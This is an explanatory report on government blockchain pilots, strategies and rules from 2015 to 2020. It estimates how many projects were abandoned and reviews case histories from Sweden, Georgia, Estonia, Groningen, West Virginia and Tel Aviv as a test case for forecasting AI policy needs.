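# What Government Responses to Blockchain Reveal About Forecasting AI Policy Needs

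## Blockchain and the government response to it, 2015–2020

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, in which each batch of entries is cryptographically linked to the one before so that later changes can be detected. The technique became widely known in 2009 with the launch of Bitcoin, a form of electronic cash that works without a bank. Between 2015 and 2020, governments tried blockchain for land registers, academic certificates and city vouchers, published plans to build public services on it, and wrote rules for crypto-assets, the tradable digital tokens (bitcoin among them) that a blockchain records. In *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues (2020) concluded that blockchain projects had so far had minimal impact on the public sector. Officials setting policy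 for artificial intelligence (AI) can use the episode as a test case because it began with large claims and enough time has passed to check them.

### How a blockchain works

The basic tool is the hash function, which turns any piece of data, from a single word to a large file, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, always returns 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. Two people with copies of a long document can therefore check whether the copies match by comparing 64 characters.

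Entries in a blockchain sit in blocks. Each block has a header, and the header contains a hash of the block's own entries together with the hash of the previous block's header. If H stands for the hash function, then

hash of header *n* = H(hash of header *n* − 1, hash of entries *n*, time, other details)

If somebody alters an entry in block 40, the hash of that block's entries changes. The hash of its header then changes too and no longer matches the one stored in block 41. Correcting the stored hash changes block 41's own header hash, which then no longer matches the one in block 42, and so on to the end of the chain.

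A blockchain resists forgery because many parties hold copies of the record and follow a common rule, called a consensus mechanism, for agreeing on the next block. The links between blocks are not enough on their own, because someone who held the only copy could change block 40 and recompute every later hash.

In an open blockchain such as Bitcoin's, anyone may propose the next block, so the rule has to stop one person from posing as thousands. Bitcoin does this by making each proposal require a lot of computation. A proposer must find a number that, when added to the block's header, produces a hash below a set target, and the only known method is trial and error. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a small version of the puzzle, in which a computer added successive numbers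 to the word "blockchain" until the hash began with six zeros. This took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. Requiring a seventh zero raised the count to 934,224,175 guesses and the time to 78 minutes. Each extra zero makes the puzzle sixteen times harder on average, and the larger increase here was due to chance. Checking an answer takes a single hash. A forger rewriting an old block must redo this work for that block and every block since, faster than everyone else combined, which in practice means controlling more than half of the network's computing power.

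Only approved organisations may run or write to a permissioned blockchain, the kind most governments tried. Yaga and colleagues compare it to a company's internal network and an open blockchain to the public internet. Because the members know one another and can expel or sue anyone who cheats, they can skip the puzzle and agree on blocks quickly and with little computation. However, the owner or consortium in charge can replace any number of blocks by legitimate means.

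### A record without a trusted keeper

Blockchain meets a fairly narrow need. In *SoK*, Ruoti, Kaiser and colleagues (2019) analysed 132 industry documents to separate the technology's properties from the hype around it. They describe its original purpose as letting parties share a system when they don't trust one another, or any third party, to run it alone. Each party keeps a copy of the record and checks what is added, so a few dishonest members cannot corrupt it unnoticed. The parties must still trust the group as a whole.

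A government rarely has this problem, because it is usually the trusted keeper itself. A state office records who owns which land, and courts settle disputes about ownership. Lindman and colleagues point out that public trust in such offices comes from elections, due process and the rule of law, and that nobody quite knows what technical trust would add. Some public decisions also fit badly into a ledger. A computer can completely record an isolated event such as a payment, but when there are two rival legal claims to one house, somebody with authority has to choose between them.

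A permissioned blockchain is easier for a government to control, but if one ministry approves every participant and can rewrite the record, citizens must trust that ministry much as they did when it ran a database. No blockchain can check what happens outside it, so it would preserve a false entry like any other. Ruoti and colleagues describe how a dishonest participant could attach two digital tokens to one physical asset, or issue a token with no asset behind it.

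The exceptions follow from the same logic. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonian officials wanted protection against insiders who might quietly alter health or property records. They adopted a system that stores hashes of the records separately from the records themselves, so that any alteration can be detected. In this case, the record keeper had a reason to distrust its own staff. Agencies or countries are in a similar position when they need a shared record but will not let any single member run it.

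### Pilots, strategies and rules

Governments had other roles in blockchain besides buying it. Lindman and colleagues, drawing on earlier OECD work, list four: regulator, funder, convener and service provider. Regulators write rules. Funders and conveners tend to produce strategies, which are plans that commit a government to some future use or level of adoption. Service providers run pilots, which are time-limited trials with few or no ordinary users.

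The government response began with rules. In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services issued the BitLicense, a licensing regime for firms that transmit, hold, exchange or issue virtual currency in dealings with New Yorkers. It was the first comprehensive framework from a state agency and took two years of drafting and public comment, according to the National Law Review's *New York Releases Final BitLicense Rules* (2015). *New York State Releases Final BitLicense Regulation*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the supervision of these firms as comparable to that of banks. The regime was still in force in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

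In January 2016, *Distributed Ledger Technology*, a report by the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, gave official backing to large claims about blockchain in public services. A distributed ledger is any record that several parties hold in common, and blockchain is the best-known type. Walport wrote that the technology could help governments collect taxes, deliver benefits, issue passports and record land ownership. He asked for ministerial leadership, a road map and a city-scale trial. Brecknell's *Blockchain pilots should form part of city deals* (2016) reported that the uses he wanted government to test included welfare payments. Other governments later made commitments, some with dates. Dubai, for example, chose 2020 for its move to blockchain. The European Commission and European states formed a partnership to build the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure,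 a shared network for cross-border public services. In 2019 they picked its first four uses, which included diplomas and data exchange between customs and tax authorities.

Pilots became common around 2017. In Sweden, registering a property sale could take up to six months. The land registry, Lantmäteriet, joined a consortium that built a permissioned blockchain to let the parties to a sale follow the sale through a shared workflow. The system depended on Lantmäteriet to guarantee who owned the land. The consortium showed that it could carry out transfers this way, then suspended the project in 2018–2019.

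In June 2018, during the blockchain boom, Berryhill, Bourgery and Hanson cautioned in *Blockchains Unchained* (2018), a guide for public servants, that hype about new technologies often overstates their practical uses. The guide identified over 200 blockchain initiatives in 46 countries. Two years later, the OECD's *Wanted* publicly asked officials for examples that had worked and examples that had not, and observed that many projects were stuck at the pilot stage or had fizzled out. Official interest never disappeared, however. In April 2026, NIST held a workshop on blockchain security and on how to make different blockchains work together (NIST, 2026).

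### The forecasting question

Officials at the time would have found this advice hard to reconcile. Walport warned that a government that waited for "perfect" solutions would miss its chance to shape the technology and to buy versions that suited the public sector. Yaga and colleagues expected the hype to die down and blockchain to become one more tool, and they told organisations to start from a problem and use a blockchain only where it fitted. Walport's case for acting early is reasonable, but he assumed that the technology would last, which was in doubt. The NIST advice is useful to an agency deciding what to buy, but not to a legislature deciding what to regulate.

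A government faced with a new technology and large claims for it needs a way to judge whether the technology will last and what policy it needs. A technology may need policy even if some of its proposed uses fail. For example, a land registry may have no use for a blockchain, but if thousands of people put their savings into crypto-assets, lawmakers still have to deal with the savers.

A forecast can start from what happened in similar past cases. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks and the plans look sound, but the customer learns that fifteen of the builder's last twenty kitchens finished late. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases the customer has chosen as comparable. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, in this example the 75 per cent that finished late. The customer can start from 75 per cent and adjust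 for whatever is unusual about this job.

Choosing the reference class is most of the difficulty. Perhaps only four of the twenty kitchens were in old houses like the customer's, and all four ran late. The base rate for those four is 100 per cent, but it rests on much less evidence, and the forecaster can't calculate which figure to use.

It is not always clear which projects count as blockchain projects. Estonia's engineers began their work on linked hashes independently of Bitcoin, and Estonian officials are careful to call the result "blockchain-backed", so whether it counts as a blockchain success depends on how strictly the term is defined. The OECD included Tel Aviv's 2019 digital currency pilot among its blockchain cases because the company behind it had planned to move to a blockchain later, although the pilot ran on a central server. Classification matters even more for AI, because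 a base rate from blockchain projects carries over only to the extent that the two technologies belong in the same class. Lindman and colleagues listed the idea that blockchain is a generic solution, like AI, as a myth and judged blockchain's uses to be much narrower.

### What counts as abandoned or vindicated

A base rate also requires a clearly defined outcome. The definitions below apply to each kind of response. A response that ended without an announcement still counts as ended, which matters because the press covers launches more than endings.

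| Kind of response | Abandoned | Vindicated |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The project ended, lost its users or moved to another technology | People still use it, and it brings a benefit that depends on blockchain |
| Strategy | The government dropped the plan, replaced it or stopped pursuing it | The government met the dated target |
| Rule | The government repealed or replaced it, or no activity remains for it to govern | Authorities still apply it to an activity that exists and matters |

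For pilots, the condition about benefit matters most. The Dutch city of Groningen offered low-income residents discounts through the Stadjerspas, a digital voucher that ran on a permissioned blockchain for about three years. It gained more than 20,000 registered users, who redeemed over 4,000 vouchers a month. The operators then moved it to a more traditional database, and the service continued. Lindman and colleagues count this as a success because their test is whether a service went live and found users. The service was implemented, meaning that it passed into routine use after any trial had ended, but a forecast about blockchain should record the case as abandoned because the service stopped using blockchain.

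Deciding whether a benefit depends on blockchain takes judgement, and assessors can be generous to the technology. The Indian state of Karnataka built a system for certifying students' documents that held 1.35 million of them by March 2020. Lindman and colleagues concede that a similar system could work without blockchain, but rate the technology as vital because students can control who sees their documents. A stricter assessor would ask whether an ordinary database with good access controls could give students the same control. Some pilots will fit neither column, such as a service that people still use but would work equally well on a database.

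A project can also be classed as abandoned without having failed. Sweden's land registry project stopped after meeting its goal of showing that blockchain property transfers could work. It may have been money well spent, but it counts as abandoned because nobody in Sweden now transfers a house that way as a result.

A strategy is easier to score if it contains a date and a quantity. The European partnership's stated aim, to deliver cross-border public services using blockchain, has neither, so almost any later outcome could pass for progress. A government that misses a date has not necessarily abandoned its plan and may still be pursuing it. Meeting a target shows that the plan's forecast was correct, but not that the plan was a good idea, since a government might meet its target exactly without making anybody better off.

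Rules need a separate test because they have no users to count and seldom set a date for achieving a result. The BitLicense passes if New York still enforces it and firms still deal in crypto-assets there on a significant scale. It could pass this test and still be too costly or badly drafted. Bans are harder to assess because a completely effective ban would leave no activity to govern, so the sensible check is whether the activity persists where it is legal.

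Applying a test meant for one kind of government response to another gives misleading results. The Swedish pilot is a triumph if judged by whether it met its stated goal. Asking whether the BitLicense brings a benefit that depends on blockchain makes little sense, since a legislature may regulate something precisely because it does harm. Combining the results for pilots and rules is also misleading. If 90 of 100 pilots ended while all ten rules stayed in force, the combined rate of abandonment would be 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the pilots and zero for the rules.

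## Counting the pilots and finding what became of them

Most of the blockchain projects that governments began between 2015 and 2020 have probably ended, but nobody knows the exact share. The best records, which are European, are consistent with about 40 to 90 per cent having been abandoned by late 2026, depending on what one assumes about old projects whose outcomes nobody recorded. The upper half of that range is more plausible. The range is wide because the people who compiled the records wanted to show what governments were trying, and they had little information when a project stopped.

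### Deciding what to count

It is hard to say which projects belong to a government. *Selected Blockchain Cases In The Public Sector (JRC131202)*, from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, lists 167 European cases. The first ten include a University of Trento scheme to keep a register of faked images, a Luxembourg non-profit that sets rules for running blockchains, and a pension back office from APG, a Dutch pension manager that is listed under central government. A count of only public authorities' projects would exclude at least the university and the non-profit. If the count covered everything that receives public money, it would include both and would probably show more abandonment, since research projects often end with their grants.

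The analyst must also decide whether to count a shared system as one project or many. Estonia's system for protecting records, for example, covers more than 60 services. Lindman and colleagues report that Voatz, a US voting app that used a blockchain, had served more than 60 election pilots by 2020, most with a few hundred voters. Counting each system once makes more sense if the question is how often a government's decision to try blockchain succeeds, because a government usually makes that decision once for the whole system.

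The count needs a cut-off for start years because recent projects have not had time to fail. A project that began in 2020 has had about six years by late 2026, long enough for a trial to become a service or stop, while one that began in 2025 may reasonably still be a trial. The start year itself can be uncertain. In *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies*, Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024) sometimes had to estimate it from the publication date of the source in which they found the project.

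Someone then has to decide each project's status. The project team knows the most about it but has a reason to judge it favorably. An outside compiler lacks that motive but usually relies on published material, which may be years old. The status a project receives depends as much on the criteria as on who applies them, as Groningen's vouchers showed.

The date of the check matters too, because a service can be in use one year and gone the next. A fair count therefore checks every project's status as of the same date, or at least after the same number of years. None of the published inventories does this.

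### What the inventories contain

The OECD's 2018 list covers the most countries, with over 200 initiatives in 46. It recorded activity at the height of interest in blockchain, and "initiatives" are more loosely defined than pilots. Analysts can use the list to see how much governments were starting, but not how much of it lasted.

When the OECD returned to the subject and asked officials for their experiences, it ranked live services with users first, services within four months of launch second, and stories of failure last. Such a request would tend to turn up successes, which makes the shortage of them in the resulting list more significant. Lindman and colleagues printed 14 examples under a heading that described them as having users. Of these, Groningen's vouchers had already left blockchain, Sweden had suspended its land registry trial, and Tel Aviv's digital currency had shut down.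 Six more are listed as missing information about users or use, and a procurement system in the Spanish region of Aragón was still in limited testing. That leaves four with some evidence of continuing use, of which only Estonia's is run by a state agency across a whole government.

The OECD chose these 14 examples because they had users, yet three had ended, so the rate among ordinary pilots was presumably higher. Lindman and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 7 per cent of respondents had deployed blockchain or expected to do so within 12 months. They considered even this figure optimistic.

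The European Commission's inventories are larger and more systematic. *European Landscape on the Use of Blockchain Technology by the Public Sector* (Martin Bosch, Tangi and Burian, December 2022) analysed the 167 national, regional and local government cases mentioned above. The compilers gathered these through surveys, workshops, interviews and web searches, but the Joint Research Centre warns users not to treat the list as complete or systematic. Martin Bosch and colleagues saw a positive overall trend but wrote that administrations had many steps to take before blockchain could solve their real problems.

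The Commission then set up Public Sector Tech Watch, an observatory that collects cases of AI, blockchain and other new technologies in European administrations. Its first report, *Mapping Innovation in the EU Public Services* (Brizuela, Montino and colleagues, 2024), defines a use case as a solution at any stage from pilot to full implementation. The observatory's compilers find most cases in academic papers, sector studies, official documents and the press. They check each one, classify it under a common scheme and publish it. They add new cases every month and review the existing ones every six months.

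The observatory's second report, from November 2024, covers 270 blockchain cases, using data from May of that year. It lists 64 per cent of them as pilots, 17 per cent as implemented and the remaining 19 per cent under other statuses, such as "in development". Italy has the most cases (48), followed by the Netherlands (33) and Spain (28). Brizuela and colleagues take the large share of pilots to mean that public administrations are still in the early stages of experimenting with blockchain.

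That reading suits a project from 2023 but not one from 2017. A seven-year-old trial still labelled "pilot" has stalled, ended, or gone into service without the compilers noticing. Brizuela and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they advise administrations to judge early whether a project can be implemented, so that fewer pilots are discontinued.

The case list has grown since. Arias Sierra's *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration* uses a copy from 4 March 2026 that held 2,291 cases, 346 of them on blockchain. Some of the 76 additional blockchain cases may be old projects that the compilers found late. Arias Sierra examines only the AI cases, so the status figures used here remain those of May 2024. Anyone repeating the exercise would need to state which version of the list they used, because the live version, the Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech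 Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023), changes monthly. Its *PSTW November 2024* (2024) preserves the 1,617 cases behind the second report.

### How much weight the 17 per cent can bear

Seventeen per cent of 270 is about 46 projects. If the 270 were a random sample from a much larger population of European projects, the usual formula would show how far chance might have moved the figure:

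standard error = √(0.17 × 0.83 / 270) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval, taken as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 12.5 to 21.5 per cent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for proportions well below one half, gives 13 to 22 per cent.

The sample is not random, however, because projects entered the list through being written about or reported. Brizuela and colleagues say that their data are not statistically representative and do not support robust comparisons across time or between technologies. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the other errors are larger. If 100 European projects closed before any compiler heard of them, the implemented share would be 46 of 370, or 12 per cent. With 200 such projects, it would be 10 per cent. Both figures fall below the interval.

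The choice of unit can also raise the figure. If an analyst split a single implemented entry, such as Estonia's, into 60 services, the list would have 105 implemented cases out of 329, or 32 per cent, without any change in Estonia itself.

The 46 implemented cases are only candidates for vindication, which also requires a benefit that depends on blockchain. The observatory records benefits for each case, such as better services or more transparency. But Brizuela and colleagues explain that many projects have had no formal evaluation, so they based most of these entries on informed projections and expectations.

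### How ended projects stay on the books

The Commission's 2022 list can label a project as a pilot or in development years after it stopped. Nine of the first ten cases on the list began between 2016 and 2019. Of those nine, one is listed as implemented (a Lombardy scheme for free nursery places), four as pilots and four as in development. Sweden's land registry trial is listed as in development, although the consortium had suspended it by 2019. A project to give immigrants a digital wallet for their documents has an end year of 2019 but is still listed as a pilot. Nine entries from the top of a list are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

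Some status labels may also result from bulk editing. Five of the ten entries cite an earlier Commission study of pioneering projects, the Joint Research Centre's *Blockchain for digital government*. The entry for a digital identity scheme in the Swiss city of Zug misquotes the study's subtitle, with "In developments" in place of "implementations". Somebody seems to have used search and replace to change one status to another and accidentally changed the subtitle too. If so, the Zug scheme may once have been listed with a more advanced status.

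The newer database, the Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch Latest Dataset Of Selected Cases*, labels discontinued projects "Not in use". An Austrian system for profiling job seekers has this label, but its end year is blank. Other projects in the March 2026 copy have end years as late as 2030, which can only be plans. An analyst therefore can't find the closures by looking for projects with an end year. The six-monthly reviews may not catch all the closures either. In the same copy, two of the first five entries had last changed in September 2024, almost 18 months earlier. That date may show the last edit rather than the last check, but a check that relies on published sources will miss any closure that nobody has reported.

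Often nobody has counted the pilots or found out what became of them. Lindman and colleagues describe projects that an organisation launched with a press release and that later seemed to disappear when they ran into trouble. One entrepreneur told them that his start-up had been entirely unprepared for the attention its first concepts received. National television sometimes showed kick-off presentations that were little more than mock-ups. Someone compiling a list of pilots from press coverage will find such projects easily but may never learn that they closed. Lindman and colleagues also mention projects that carried on when they should have stopped, which any list would show as active.

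Compilers can also miss successes, since a pilot may pass into routine use without an announcement. This is probably less common than an unannounced closure, because an agency with a working service has good reason to publicize it, and its users will notice it.

Projects from after 2020 cause a different problem, because Brizuela and colleagues give one status split for all 270 cases, whatever their start year. Across all the technologies in the database, 60 per cent of cases began in 2020 or later. The cross-border projects suggest that many of the blockchain cases are recent too. They grew from 13 per cent of the 167 cases in the 2022 inventory (about 22) to 26 per cent of the 270 in 2024 (about 70), which accounts for nearly half of the growth in the list. Brizuela and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to more initiatives and pilots at EU level and to a surge of trials in exchanging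 university credentials. Many of these projects are probably too young to judge, and they make the implemented share look lower than it would be for the older projects alone.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that 100 of the 270 cases began after 2020 and that only five of those had reached implementation by May 2024. Then 41 of the 170 older cases, or 24 per cent, would have been implemented, compared with 17 per cent of the whole list. Filtering the cases by start year would replace these guesses with real numbers, but it would not show which of the old pilots had closed.

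### A low and a high estimate

Estimating an abandonment rate from these figures requires assumptions about three groups: implemented projects that have since ended, old pilots whose outcome is unknown, and ended projects that were never listed. The table starts from the 270 cases and treats them all as dating from 2015–2020.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 46 implemented cases, how many have since ended | 0 | 10 |
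| Of the other 224 cases, how many have ended | 112 | 224 |
| How many ended projects are missing from the list | 0 | 68 |
| Share abandoned by late 2026 | 112 of 270 (41%) | 302 of 338 (89%) |

The low estimate assumes that every implemented service still runs on blockchain and that half of the other cases survive in some form. This is generous, because it implies that for every case the compilers recorded as implemented, more than two that they recorded as pilots or unfinished work are still going.

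The high estimate assumes that every case without the "implemented" label has ended. It also assumes that implemented services have dropped out at the rate found in the OECD's list of examples with users, three in 14, which gives ten of the 46. Finally, it adds one unlisted closure for every four listed cases, which is a guess because nobody has counted the projects that left no trace. The guess hardly matters, since the high estimate would be 234 of 270, or 87 per cent, without it.

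Almost all of the gap between the two estimates comes from the old pilots. The same assumptions give 38 and 85 per cent for the hypothetical older group of 170 cases, so the problem of start years shifts the range by only a few percentage points. The estimates depend mainly on how many of the 224 are still in use.

The evidence favours a small number. Any trial from 2015–2020 that was still a "pilot" in May 2024 had gone more than three years without a launch that the compilers could find, and launches are the events most likely to leave a public record. The OECD looked for live services in 2020, and Lindman and colleagues still concluded that few projects had moved beyond small pilots. An analyst who needs a single figure could use 75 per cent, which is the result if ten of the implemented services have ended, one in seven of the other cases survives and no closures are missing from the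 list. That figure is a judgement, so anyone who quotes it should also give the range.

A modest amount of fieldwork would improve on this. The case list names the organisation responsible for each project, so a researcher could draw 60 cases at random from those that began by 2020 and ask each organisation whether anybody still uses the system and whether it still runs on blockchain. If 45 of the 60 had ended, the estimated share of projects that had ended would be 75 per cent, give or take 11 points. This would be far more informative than adding a hundred more unverified entries to the list, though it would still miss projects that were never listed.

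### The United States, India and the missing worldwide rate

Evidence from the United States is harder to turn into a rate. *Governments are turning to blockchain for public good* (Turner Lee and Wang, 2025) is more favourable to the technology than the OECD was, but it describes US states and cities as having investigated possible uses, while its examples of blockchain already at work in elections or identification come from other countries. An investigation can be anything from a committee report to a working trial, so an analyst has no clear set of projects to follow up. Voatz's 60 or so elections don't provide a rate either, because they were repeated trials of one company's product.

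Murali (2018), in *Most government blockchain projects in India are stuck at the starting blocks*, found that almost none of India's public blockchain projects had got past a proof of concept, a small demonstration that an idea can work. Some had never got beyond a memorandum of understanding. Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, the two states furthest ahead, had announced plans in June 2017 for land registers and other records, with timetables of a year or less. Those timetables had run out by the time Murali wrote in August 2018.

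The main exception was in Amaravati, then the planned capital of Andhra Pradesh, where a company had reportedly added about 83,000 land records to a blockchain by March 2018. The state's IT adviser called it a small experiment. An executive whose company worked with several state governments told Murali that departments often did not reply once a proof of concept was complete, and that developers could not continue without money from them. A project can end this way without anyone deciding to end it, so officials have nothing to announce.

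Murali's findings support the view that most pilots stalled, but they are limited evidence. Few of the officials in charge were available for comment, and the article gives no total from which to calculate a percentage. It was also published in August 2018, too early to include what may be India's largest success, Karnataka's system for certifying students' documents, which went live in November 2019.

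A worldwide rate would require a list of every government project, with a common definition and a recent check on each, and no such list exists. Adding up the partial lists would count the Swedish land registry trial twice, because it appears in both the OECD's and the Commission's, and most countries outside Europe have no comparable inventory. The rate would also depend on whether every project counts equally. By 2020, a blockchain invoicing system in the Chinese province of Guangdong was available to more than 7,000 companies and had registered over 10 million invoices. In a rate calculated by project, it would count the same as Aragón's test with 24 public tenders.

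## Why a few projects lasted and most did not

In 2020 Lindman and colleagues revisited a list of 200 public-sector blockchain projects that the Illinois Blockchain Initiative had compiled by 2017, and few still seemed to exist. Most left too little documentation to explain why, but six projects, from Sweden, Georgia, Estonia, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, have fuller records. Four of them ended or dropped blockchain. The two that lasted longest, in Georgia and Estonia, used it only to store hashes of records that stayed in ordinary databases.

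### Sweden's property sales

A Swedish property sale took four months on average from signed contract to transfer, according to Blockchange, a research project on social uses of blockchain. Everybody trusted the land registry, Lantmäteriet, most, but it became involved late, so a sale did not appear in the register until long after the contract was signed. In the meantime, the other parties had to prepare and check paper documents.

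The consortium's blockchain let all the parties to a property sale see a record of each step, and they identified themselves by mobile phone. It held no document that would give its holder ownership of a property. According to the project's own report, *The Land Registry in the blockchain* (2017), a thief could therefore steal a property only by starting a new sale under a false identity.

The system never had ordinary users. Lantmäteriet and its partners, including two banks, a telecoms company and the start-up ChromaWay, got as far as a full demonstration, which CoinDesk reported in *Sweden's Land Registry Demos Live Transaction on a Blockchain*. Lantmäteriet's chief digital officer considered the agency technologically "quite ready", but Swedish law did not accept digital signatures on property sales, as the trade publication CIO Dive noted. The EU's data protection regulation added new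 requirements midway through the project.

The consortium then suspended the trial. Its consultants had estimated savings of up to €100 million, but Lindman and colleagues attribute many of the benefits to replacing paper, which Sweden could have done without a blockchain.

### Georgia's land titles

Georgia's land records were patchy after the Soviet collapse and years of corruption. On the Black Sea coast, rival claims to the same land were common, according to the news site Eurasianet. The government began to fix this in 2004, twelve years before it tried blockchain. It dismissed the old registries, rebuilt the National Agency of Public Registry as a self-financing body, and digitised the maps and titles. The agency began charging an official fee for fast service, which people had previously paid bribes to get.

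In 2016 the agency and Bitfury, a Bitcoin company, added a blockchain to the digital register. For each registration, the system stores the time and a hash of the documents on a permissioned blockchain linked to Bitcoin's. According to U4SSC's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, the full details of ownership remain in the agency's own database. Anyone checking a title later can hash the document again to see whether it has changed.

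Buyers and sellers did not need to learn anything new. A web page about the project from Exonum, Bitfury's blockchain product, describes the existing process as "kept intact", with timestamps added. By 2020, Bitfury was reporting 1.5 million timestamped titles.

Blockchain then got much of the credit for Georgia's clean land registry. *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), an article from the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives most of the credit to the earlier reforms. Georgia's score on an international index of perceived corruption rose strongly after 2004 and levelled off after 2016. The index shows no gain from blockchain, though it is weak evidence about one registry because it covers the whole country.

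According to the article, the project came about after Bidzina Ivanishvili, the billionaire founder of the governing party, invited Bitfury to Georgia in 2015 with an offer of cheap loans, almost-free land and subsidised electricity. The company then encouraged the government to test its technology. Nobody compared blockchain with the alternatives beforehand, and a 2019 case study found no evaluation of the project's cost-efficiency.

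In late 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) for help finding more uses for blockchain. Ahma and Al-Saleh (2021), in *Harnessing blockchain to facilitate digital transformation*, describe the results, which included a register of debtors and a site for auctioning property. They also describe Sweden's "blockchain land registry" in the present tense, as a system that keeps land titles secure, although the Swedish consortium had suspended its trial by 2019. Another of their examples is a debt project in Groningen that Lindman and colleagues list as only a concept. An official reading the article would have thought that blockchain had a better record than it did.

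The agency's next large project got its results without blockchain, although its name suggests otherwise. A smart contract is normally a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction when set conditions are met. Georgia's Smart Contract is an online service for selling property at a distance. Grigolia and Gabriadze (2024), in *Smart Contract*, an account by two people who worked on land projects at the agency, set out the steps:

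1. The buyer and seller prove their identities by camera, with an official on a video call.
2. The official draws up the contract using data from the property register.
3. The buyer's money moves into an escrow account, where the bank holds it until the agency decides on the registration.
4. If the agency approves, the bank pays the seller. If it refuses, the money goes back to the buyer.

Grigolia and Gabriadze listed blockchain among the features still to be added. The first sale, of a Tbilisi property priced at 440,000 lari, took place on 6 November 2024 between a Georgian living in Sweden and another in Georgia. Jashiashvili and Grigolia (2026), in *Groundbreaking Smart Contracts in Land Registration*, credit AI-based identity checks and automated links between the systems involved.

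The Swedish consortium wanted something similar, a faster sale in which buyer and seller need not meet or trust each other. Georgia achieved it with a database, a video link and a bank. At first the service handled only sales with one registered owner and no mortgage, so the same design might not have handled every Swedish sale.

In 2026 the agency extended the service to people registering as sole traders. National Agency of Public Registry's *Register as an Individual Entrepreneur from Anywhere in the World* (2026) repeats the agency's claim to have been the first public institution to apply blockchain to property registration. The agency did not say there whether it still adds timestamps to the 2016 system. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice signed a memorandum with another supplier, the blockchain platform Hedera (Rahimova, *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use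 in public registry*, 2025). A joint working group is looking at how to move registry data to a blockchain, according to National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025).

The land registry is therefore a success as of late 2026, but the case for its blockchain is unproven. An ordinary database already did the registry's main work. The hashes could expose later tampering that the database alone might not, but U4 knew of no case of anyone tampering with the records. The hashes may have deterred people, or nobody may have been trying. The agency could have stored the hashes with an independent body instead of on a blockchain.

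### Estonia's integrity records

Estonia's system guards against insiders who might alter a state record and then the log that would show the change. When an agency saves a record, the system sends a hash of it to a service run by the Estonian company Guardtime, which links the hashes together over time. The record never leaves the agency. To hide a change, an insider would also have to alter the linked hashes, which other participants can check.

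State agencies use Estonia's system, and most citizens have no reason to know that it exists. Estonia made its first efforts public in 2008 and introduced the system for its succession (inheritance) register in 2012. By 2020 the system also protected the health, property and business registers and the digital court system. Confirmed use up to that year already makes it one of the longest-lived projects of its kind.

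Researchers and officials describe Estonia's system differently. Lindman and colleagues call it a permissioned blockchain because it links hashes and has a process for reaching consensus on them. But one company hosts the chain of hashes, and the chain stores no government records, which is why Estonian officials use only the term "blockchain-backed". Under a strict definition, which requires many computers to keep the shared record, the system is better described as a timestamping service that uses one component of blockchain.

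An ordinary database would not have protected Estonia's records, because the threat came from the people who run the database. But the state could have got much of the same protection by publishing one combined hash of all its records in several newspapers every day, since no insider could recall the printed copies. Estonia's experience is therefore good evidence for linked hashes with outside witnesses, but much weaker evidence that government services should run on a blockchain.

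### Groningen's vouchers

Groningen wanted to stop people from using the same discount voucher twice. Each resident's phone displayed a code, the provider scanned it, and a program on a permissioned blockchain checked that the voucher was valid. The city paid the provider later. Fraud fell considerably, but mainly because the city had replaced paper with a digital system, and any central database could also have marked the vouchers as used.

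Dutchchain, the start-up that built the service, had moved large parts of it to a conventional database for a time. When the city put the contract out to tender, it did not require blockchain, and the winning bidder chose not to use it.

Between 2016 and 2019 Groningen ran at least six blockchain pilots, including schemes for counting votes, sharing parking rights and selling home-generated electricity to poorer neighbours. Four remained concepts, two reached a working test, and only the vouchers gained many users. The neutral tender is probably the clearest evidence on blockchain's value in any of these histories, because bidders could choose any technology. Few other governments assessed blockchain in a way that could have led them to choose something else.

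### Voting from abroad with Voatz

Americans living overseas often struggle to return paper ballots in time. The Boston company Voatz offered them a phone app that used biometric data to set up an account and recorded votes on a permissioned blockchain. West Virginia made the app available to some military and other overseas voters in 2018.

Security experts objected that outsiders could not properly audit the system. HackerOne, a service researchers use to report software flaws to companies, removed Voatz from its programme. In February 2020 MIT researchers showed that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote before it reached the blockchain. West Virginia dropped the app within weeks.

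Lindman and colleagues say that most of these criticisms had little to do with blockchain, since secure remote voting is extremely hard with any technology. That is a fair point, but it also explains why blockchain added so little. It protected votes after they arrived, while the most serious risks were in the phone, the network and the identity check. Other voting apps already worked without blockchain.

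### Tel Aviv's city currency

In May 2019, Tel Aviv-Yafo launched a digital currency meant to lower the cost of living and strengthen the local economy. Residents could trade the coins through a website and phone apps. During the pilot, Colu, the company behind the coins, ran them on a central server rather than a blockchain.

Colu had raised part of its money in 2018 by selling a separate crypto-asset, which later lost 90 per cent of its value. In September 2019, four months after the launch, Colu ended the project and began buying the crypto-asset back, citing regulatory and technical challenges. Even with a better database, a company that issues tradable money would take on duties that normally fall to financial institutions, and a city that promotes the money would share some of the reputational risk.

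### Comparing the histories

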